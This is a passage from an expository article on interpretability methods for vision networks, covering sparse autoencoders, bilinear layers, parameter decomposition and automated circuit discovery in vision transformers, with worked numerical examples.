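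Ordinary autoencoders may still be useful for finding curved manifolds. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, no single feature covers a whole manifold, but researchers can reconstruct the manifold from a group of features.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's features never add up exactly to the original activations, and the remainder may contain something important. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used only autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

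Whether 15% is a lot depends on the task. Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer, more and more coarsely and passed them to simple programs trained on the unrounded ones. Performance at classifying images and outlining objects barely changed until about 20% of the variance was gone. Depth estimation was more sensitive and kept 95% of its accuracy only if at most about 10% of the variance was missing.

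By this standard, an autoencoder that misses 15% is good enough for classification but not for depth. The comparison may overrate the autoencoder, though, because rounding damages all features a little, whereas an autoencoder can miss a rare feature completely and still reproduce most of the variance. Such a loss may not show in overall accuracy, as happened when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit. The test also doesn't capture how an error in an early layer would pass through all the later ones.

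### Different features from the same network

The neurons of a trained network stay the same however often somebody examines them. Learned features depend on the random numbers with which the autoencoder's training begins. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by training the same kind of autoencoder four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They paired up the directions from two runs in the way that gave the best overall match, and calculated

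```
stability = average cosine similarity of the paired directions
```

A stability of 1 would mean both runs found the same directions. A TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, had a stability of about 0.5. In one example, no direction from another run had a similarity above 0.58 to the second most important direction for recognising rabbits.

As a first approximation, they interpret the average of 0.5 as half of the concepts surviving and half being new. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees, so it can't measure how many features survived. In either case, a circuit diagram based on one run's features might look quite different after another run, even though the network hadn't changed.

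Some of the disagreement may be harmless. For example, two runs could divide the same ring of curves at different points, and each run's features, taken together, would still describe the whole ring. That wouldn't help someone who wanted to interpret the features one at a time.

Several methods make the results more repeatable. *Archetypal SAE* requires each direction to be a weighted average of observed activations. This raised stability to about the level of older techniques such as non-negative matrix factorization, and a slightly looser version reproduced the activations as well as ordinary autoencoders. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single encoder pass with a separate optimization of the feature strengths for each sample. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for strengths than the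 average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder. Strengths need a separate check because they often vary between runs even where the directions seem fairly stable, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

Repeatability is necessary, but it doesn't show that the features are the ones the network uses. A method that always returned the original neurons would be perfectly repeatable, but it would leave every polysemantic neuron as it was. A better test is whether editing a feature changes the later layers as we would expect from its label.

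### Reading features from the weights of bilinear layers

Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from activations, so the directions depend on the images used. They also show which features are present without showing how the weights produce them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoided both problems by changing the network. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input instead of applying a ReLU to one. Biases aside, the rest is algebra:

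```
hidden unit a:      (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x)  =  xᵀ (wₐ vₐᵀ) x

one output:         Σ uₐ (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x)  =  xᵀ B x,
                    where B = Σ uₐ wₐ vₐᵀ

symmetric form:     xᵀ B x = xᵀ Bᵀ x,  so use (B + Bᵀ) / 2 as B

eigenvectors:       B = Σ λᵢ eᵢ eᵢᵀ

result:             output = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²
```

Here w and v are the two lists of weights into a hidden unit, and u contains the weights from the hidden units to the chosen output, such as the score for one class. B describes how every pair of inputs affects that output. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each contributes to the output separately. The eigenvalue λ shows whether an eigenvector raises or lowers the output, and how strongly.

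The bilinear boundary detector, which computes (L − R)² from the amounts of detail on its two sides, is a simple example:

```
B = [  1  -1 ]     e₁ = ( 1, -1 ) / √2,   λ₁ = 2
    [ -1   1 ]     e₂ = ( 1,  1 ) / √2,   λ₂ = 0
```

Only the first eigenvector matters, and it represents the difference between the two sides. Squaring this difference makes the detector respond to a change in either direction.

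Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. Tracing an eigenvector back to the pixels shows it as an image. For the digit 5, the two strongest supporting eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. The eigenvectors that counted against a 5 were less intuitive, but one responded to an upward curve where the top stroke should be. For clothing, the eigenvectors mostly detected edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

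Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors from separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This is a harder test than the one for autoencoders because Pearce and colleagues retrained the network itself, but the task was much simpler and the reported similarities cover only the strongest eigenvector.

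In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues knew in advance what rule the network had to learn. It had to answer "true" if a picture resembled either a certain handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. One eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue, and it showed the target digit. Other researchers had worked out this rule from an ordinary network, but had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues found it from the weights alone, though in a bilinear network trained on the same task.

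They also used eigenvectors to find a flaw in networks trained without added noise, which had learned to rely on pixels near the edge of the picture that were active in fewer than 1% of the training images. By changing only those pixels, they could make the network misclassify other digits as one they had chosen. They designed the change from the weights, without running the network on any image.

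However, the method's eigenvectors must be at right angles, while a network's features may not be, so an eigenvector could mix several features just as a neuron does. The method also needs a meaningful output to start from. In a shallow classifier, the class scores can be used, but in the middle of a deep network Pearce and colleagues relied on features from sparse autoencoders, so the doubts about those features apply here too.

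The method also doesn't apply directly to InceptionV1, which uses ReLUs. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) suggests converting existing models by training them a little further with bilinear layers, and reports success with a language model.

Stacking bilinear layers makes the algebra harder, because each layer doubles the number of inputs that can be multiplied together. With three layers, an output can depend on products of eight inputs. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) developed a way to simplify such a network as a whole. They trained networks of one to four layers to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. These were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. The three-layer bilinear network, for example, reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the ReLU network.

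In the three-layer network, Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The remaining patterns in the first layer looked like edges and rough digits. About 90% of the weight in the next two layers came from terms that add patterns together rather than multiply them, so Dooms and colleagues could trace the strongest eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits. This also means the network was nearly linear until its last layer, and they expect deeper models to contain more complex interactions. None of these studies tested a bilinear network on ImageNet, so it is unclear whether eigenvectors would remain readable for categories as varied as dogs and cars.

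### Dividing the parameters of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition also takes its units from the weights, but doesn't require a special kind of layer. It splits the weights into components that each contain a small part of many weights. One component might contain everything involved in recognising cat faces, for example. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements: the components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Researchers have developed these methods mostly on toy networks and language models, including the language model whose emoticon predictions Braun and colleagues edited.

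Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, tried a related method on an image classifier. Instead of dividing the weights directly, it examines how small changes to them would affect the output:

1. Choose an image and, at random, the network's output for another image.
2. Calculate how a small change to each weight would move the first output towards or away from the second.
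3. Repeat this for many pairs, and learn a set of directions in the space of weights such that a few of them are enough to approximate the result for any pair.

In toy networks with known parts, the learned directions matched those parts almost perfectly. Chrisman and colleagues then looked for 100 directions in one block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact convolutional network. Some seemed to be involved in recognising animal faces, colours or backgrounds. But 40% of the directions were never used, and the rest did not reproduce 23% of the calculated effects.

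The same method missed 40% in a small language model, but the directions it found there were easier to interpret. The researchers suspect that some of the directions in the image classifier involve particular shapes that aren't obvious from whole photographs, and that highlighting the relevant pixels would make them easier to see. They used little computing power and hardly tuned the method, so the result is weak evidence of what the method could achieve.

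## Finding circuits automatically in newer vision models

Even with better units, the connections between them still have to be traced. The InceptionV1 team did this by hand, but researchers have since written algorithms that take a network and some images and return a small graph of connected parts.

### From one feature to everything in a photograph

An early method by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) prunes a convolutional network, removing the parts that contribute little to a single chosen feature and keeping those that preserve it. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few images that share a concept. It scores connections by multiplying activations by gradients, which measure how much a small change in one neuron would affect a later result. The method returns one circuit for whatever the images have in common.

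*Granular Concept Circuits* looks for several circuits in one image. The nodes are neurons, and the search begins with those for which this image is among the top 1% of the dataset. It scores each connection to the next layer in two ways:

```
sensitivity = fall in the later neuron's activation when the earlier
              neuron is set to zero, as a share of all such falls
overlap     = share of the earlier neuron's top images that are also
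              among the later neuron's top images
```

If switching off a neuron lowers the activations of three later neurons by 6, 3 and 1, the sensitivities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The method keeps a connection if its sensitivity is unusually large and its overlap is above the layer's average. It then repeats the search from the newly added neurons until no more connections qualify.

For a photograph of a scoreboard, this method produced 17 circuits in a ResNet-50, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. Across 100 images, switching off all the neurons in the circuits lowered the average class score from 17.17 to 6.41, while switching off the same number of neurons outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12. The network had also misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball, and switching off the circuit related to soccer balls raised the score for the correct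 breed.

The overlap score helps exclude unrelated neurons, but it may also exclude important connections. A line detector and a curve detector built from it can respond most strongly to different photographs. The method could therefore miss the step where a network builds a new feature from earlier ones.

### Patches, attention and the residual stream

Most of the recent work is on vision transformers. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. It adds one more list, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The lists pass through 12 layers, each with an attention step and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, and the network then uses the class token to choose a label.

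Attention moves information between patches. Each layer has 12 attention heads. For every pair of patches, a head calculates how relevant the second is to the first, and converts these relevance scores into shares that add up to 1:

```
share of patch j  = exp( score(i, j) ) / Σ exp( score(i, k) )
output at patch i = Σ  share of patch j × information from patch j
```

Suppose a patch of a dog's ear gives a score of 2 to a patch of the snout and 0 to each of two patches of grass. If these were the only patches, about 79% of the head's output at the ear would come from the snout and about 11% from each patch of grass. Unlike the weights of a convolutional filter, these shares change from image to image. The head's weights determine only how it calculates them.

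The MLP step then processes each patch separately, using an ordinary layer of neurons. Both steps add their results to the lists instead of replacing them, as the blocks of a residual network do. Researchers call this running total the residual stream:

```
after a layer = before the layer + outputs of all heads + output of the MLP
```

The input to any layer is a sum of contributions from every earlier head and MLP. An edge in a transformer circuit can represent one such contribution, even between distant layers.

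### A circuit for zebras, step by step

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, build circuits from these edges. Their nodes are attention heads and MLPs. To limit the search, they treat the heads in a layer as separate senders but as a single receiver, which leaves about 2,000 possible edges in a network with 12 layers of 12 heads. A circuit for "zebra" takes six steps:

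1. Collect 128 photographs of zebras that the network labels correctly.
2. Pair each photograph with a copy in which an image-editing program has replaced the zebra with plausible background.
3. Run the network on both versions and record every contribution to the residual stream.
4. Choose one edge in the run with zebras, and replace the contribution along it with the one from the run without zebras.
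5. If the score for "zebra" barely falls, leave the replacement in place and drop the edge from the circuit. Otherwise restore the edge.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the remaining edges.

In the following example, with invented numbers, three nodes contribute directly to the zebra score, which starts at 6. The search drops an edge if replacing its contribution lowers the score by less than 0.2.

| Sender | With zebra | Without zebra | Score after replacement | Decision |
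|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that detects grass | 2 | 2 | 6 | drop |
| MLP that detects legs | 1 | 0.9 | 5.9 | drop |
| Head that detects stripes | 3 | 0.5 | 3.4 | keep |

The grass still adds 2 to the score. Its edge drops out only because the grass is in both versions of the photograph. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it directs the search towards the object. But if a network recognised zebras partly by the savannah around them, the circuit wouldn't show it.

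Circuits for related concepts resemble each other, as we would expect. In CLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi share many edges, and the circuit for "revolver" overlaps more with those for rifles than with those for animals.

Researchers can use the same search to look for the cause of a mistake. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on a photograph changes the network's answer. For example, CLIP labeled more than half of the tested photographs "orange" when that word was written on them in large letters. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 such words by comparing photographs with and without the text. They then averaged the difference the text made to each sender in the circuit, and subtracted this direction when they ran the network on new images.

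With large text, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%. The researchers had chosen the strength of the correction to achieve a reduction of about 90%, so the more informative result is that accuracy on photographs without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Correcting the same number of random edges suppressed the attacks much less.

### Circuits made of features

The labels in the zebra example, such as "detects stripes", are also invented. The real method shows which heads and MLPs matter but not what they detect. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead uses sparse-autoencoder features as nodes, so people can inspect and label them. It takes these features from the residual stream at every layer and averages each feature's activation over all patches.

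Testing every pair of features by replacement would take too long, so the method estimates the strength of an edge from gradients:

```
strength( u → d ) = ( u − median of u )
                    × change in d per unit of u
                    × change in the class score per unit of d
```

Suppose feature u is 2 above its median, raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and raising d by 1 raises the class score by 3. The edge from u to d then has a strength of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. This estimate assumes the effects are linear, so it can be wrong if the network responds differently to large changes than to small ones.

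The search runs backwards from the last layer. It selects the most important features there, then the features in the previous layer with the strongest edges to those already selected, and so on. The resulting circuit describes one image and takes a few seconds to compute.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the three most important features in each of layers 0 to 5 mainly detected green. Detectors for round shapes appeared among the top three in layer 6, and detectors for round fruit in layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appeared in layer 9 and remained important to the end.

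The same procedure can explain a feature instead of a label if the feature's activation replaces the class score. For a detector of upper-half curves in layer 3, the circuit began with colour contrast in layer 0, followed by a line detector in layer 1 and a simpler curve detector in layer 2. The order is similar in InceptionV1, though the two networks have very different designs.

However, averaging over patches discards the position of each feature. The graph can show that line detectors contribute to a curve detector, but not whether the lines have to lie along the curve's tangent. In InceptionV1, the positions of the weights were the main evidence for this alignment. The method also represents attention only indirectly, through the gradients.

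### Does the circuit work on its own?

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour without help from the rest of the network. To measure this, researchers keep the circuit's activations and replace all others with neutral values, such as their medians:

```
faithfulness = ( score with the circuit only − score with nothing )
               / ( score with the full network − score with nothing )
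```

If the full network gives "Granny Smith" a score of 12, the circuit alone gives it 9, and an empty circuit gives it 2, faithfulness is (9 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 70%.

The residual replacement study measured this on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaging over circuits of many sizes:

| Nodes in the circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
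| Neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, with ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and the correction removes or rescales some of the paths they pass through. The correction made about as much difference in the supervised ViT as one might expect from a good choice of features, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean a network lacks a compact circuit.

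The best figures don't apply directly to the apple diagram, which has only three features per layer. Some circuits also contain an "error" node, which stands for everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce in a layer. This node can improve faithfulness without making the circuit easier to understand. One published example, for a feature that responds to the left side of objects, includes such a node.

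A related test removes the circuit and measures how much of the score disappears. This test is easier to pass, since removing random features from the supervised ViT eliminated 78.1% of the score on average, compared with 99.6% for the best circuits. *Granular Concept Circuits* relied mainly on removal, though its controls were stronger because removing random neurons did little damage. Its results show that the class score depends on the selected neurons, but not that these neurons could produce the score alone.

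A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what activates its features. The complete circuit almost reproduced the final score, but when the researchers removed the selected features in one layer, the selected features in later layers lost only 54.5% of their activation on average. The remaining activation must have come from outside the removed set.

For the circuits made of heads and MLPs, Żukowska and colleagues measured accuracy instead of a class score. In the supervised ViT, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges recognised their own class almost perfectly. The best of the faster, gradient-based methods needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

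But this test doesn't fully isolate the circuit, because all the other edges still carry contributions from the photograph without its object, including information about the background. Other studies replace the missing activations with zeros, means or medians. These choices can change the score, so percentages from different papers aren't directly comparable.

### Does the circuit survive a change of images?

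If a circuit represents how a network recognises zebras, a different set of zebra photographs should lead to the same circuit. Żukowska and colleagues searched for a circuit 20 times per class, each time with a new sample of 128 images. They compared the resulting circuits by intersection over union, the overlap score that Network Dissection applies to pixels. For example, two circuits that have 200 edges each and share 160 have a similarity of 160 / 240, or 0.67. The measured similarities were between 0.6 and 0.8. Edges that start from attention heads varied most.

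The researchers attribute this to redundancy. Suppose two heads detect stripes and either one is enough. The search drops one because losing it has little effect, and the other then becomes essential. With slightly different photographs, it might have dropped the other one instead. On this view, each search finds one of several circuits that can do the same job. However, similarity rose steadily as the researchers went from 8 images to 128, so part of the disagreement probably comes from having too few images.

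Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to keep only the stable parts. Their procedure works with any existing search method:

1. Start with 50 photographs of one class.
2. Delete each photograph with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20.
3. Search for a circuit using the remaining photographs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 circuits.
5. Keep a neuron if the evidence shows that the search would select it more than 95% of the time.

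In the main experiments, the underlying search ranks neurons in convolutional networks by how relevant they are to the class. It doesn't score edges, so the circuit includes every connection between the selected neurons.

The random deletions make a mathematical guarantee possible. Any given photograph is missing from 60% of the runs, and replacing it can't affect those runs. The replacement can therefore change a neuron's selection rate by at most 40 percentage points. A rate above 95% would stay above 55%, so the neuron would still win a majority. The general formula for the number of images that can change is

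```
r = log( 1.5 − threshold ) / log( deletion probability ), rounded down
  = log( 0.55 ) / log( 0.6 ) = 1.17, so r = 1
```

Anani and colleagues describe the circuit as unchanged by such edits, but they prove only that the majority stays the same. A neuron's rate could fall from 96% to 60%, and the procedure would then leave the neuron out. The guarantee can cover more edits if there are more photographs. With 1,000 photographs per class and a deletion probability of 99%, it covers 59 edits.

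To test these circuits, the researchers set all other neurons in a ResNet-101 to zero and measured accuracy on photographs of the circuit's own class:

| | Share of neurons kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 78% |
| Ordinary circuits | 70% | 83% |
| Certified circuits | 34% | 95% |

The higher accuracy doesn't mean the circuits are better classifiers. A program that always answered "crocodile" would classify every photograph of a crocodile correctly, and removing neurons that support other classes pushes a network in this direction. The effect is extreme on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, where the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails isn't faithful to what the network does. The researchers also measured the accuracies in the table on the same photographs they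 used to find the circuits.

For digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons discarded as unstable responded to hands and wrists. This suggests that instability can help identify features that merely accompany an object. Certification helped much less in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy.

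### Concept graphs from learned weights

The methods so far derive each circuit from particular images. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) also construct a graph for the whole network. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the transformer's MLPs. The transcoder turns each MLP's input into a small number of active features and uses them to predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones.

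The nodes of the graph are the transcoder's features. Each feature has one list of weights that determines what activates it, and others that determine what it adds to later layers. The edge between two features comes from multiplying these lists:

```
weight( s → t ) = ( sum of what s adds between s and t ) · ( what activates t )
```

If a feature for stripes adds (2, 0, 1) and a feature for zebras has activating weights (1, 1, 1), the edge between them has a weight of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which we can calculate without an image.

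A large weight may still connect features that are almost never active together, like the interference weights in the small language model discussed earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active. If stripes and zebras are active together in 2% of cases, an edge of 3 between them becomes 0.06. If a keyboard feature has an edge of 5 to zebras but the two are active together in only 0.01% of cases, that edge becomes 0.0005.

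To test the graph, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten features with the strongest edges for each class by their average activations. They compared this with choosing the features in other ways:

| Choice of ten features | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Largest raw weights | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Most often active together | 50% | 72% | 62% |
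| Weight × frequency | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The combination lowered accuracy the most in every model, so the weights contain useful information beyond how often features coincide. The evidence is strongest for CLIP and the supervised ViT. For DINO, the combination lowered accuracy by only 5 points more than raw weights did, and even removing random features changed CLIP's accuracy by 6 points.

Chen and colleagues call the graph "input-invariant" because it stays the same whichever image the transformer processes. But it still depends on data, because the frequencies come from a collection of images and the transcoder was also trained on images. The weights are also those of the transcoder, not the transformer it imitates. The researchers acknowledge that the graph reflects attention only indirectly and doesn't fully capture causal relations.

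The transcoder can also produce circuits for individual images, using gradients. Chen and colleagues used these circuits to correct a bird classifier that had learned to associate waterbirds with water. They found one circuit for images with land backgrounds and another for images with water backgrounds, and removed the features that appeared in only one of them. On images with land backgrounds, accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds.

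### What "circuit" now means

In "Zoom In", a circuit was a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Newer methods use the word for several kinds of graph:

| Method | Nodes | Edges | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Granular Concept Circuits* | Neurons | Effect of switching a neuron off, and shared top images | One or more query images, plus a dataset for comparison |
| Residual replacement model | Autoencoder features | Estimated effect on the class score | One image per circuit |
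| Anani and colleagues, vision experiments | Neurons | All connections between selected neurons | About 50 per class |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Heads and MLPs | Effect of replacing a contribution | 128 pairs per class |
| Chen and colleagues, whole network | Transcoder features | Learned weights × frequency | A dataset, but no particular input |

Most of these graphs depend on activations, for good reasons. The patches that attention connects vary from image to image, so a transformer has no fixed grid of weights like the one between two curve detectors. Activations can show which large weights matter in practice. The methods are also fast enough to apply to many images or classes, whereas the InceptionV1 team spent months on ten neurons.

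The graphs can also be useful without fully explaining the model. Both the residual replacement model and the transcoder showed that a classifier associated freight cars with graffiti. Removing one such misleading feature for each of seven classes made the classifier better at distinguishing the real objects from the misleading cues alone (its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904) and barely changed its overall accuracy. Earlier work had identified these shortcuts, so the experiments are tests of the methods rather than new discoveries.

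The main argument against the change is that a list of important connections isn't an algorithm. Olah and Cammarata could write new weights for the curve circuit from a rule about lines and tangents, but nobody could rebuild a zebra detector from a list of heads and MLPs. A graph based on activations may also fail on images unlike those used to find it. The graph also depends on what the researchers compare those images with, as the missing grass in the zebra circuit shows.

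Despite these objections, the automatic methods can still help researchers understand algorithms. A search that reduces 2,000 edges to 200 leaves researchers far fewer to examine, and Żukowska and colleagues suggest studying which neurons carry the information along each remaining edge. Researchers would still have to work out what those neurons compute.

Language models may eventually do some of that work, but an early test of their ability to read weights directly was discouraging. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools. The model found real patterns in the output layers, but it described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as one trained on animal photographs.
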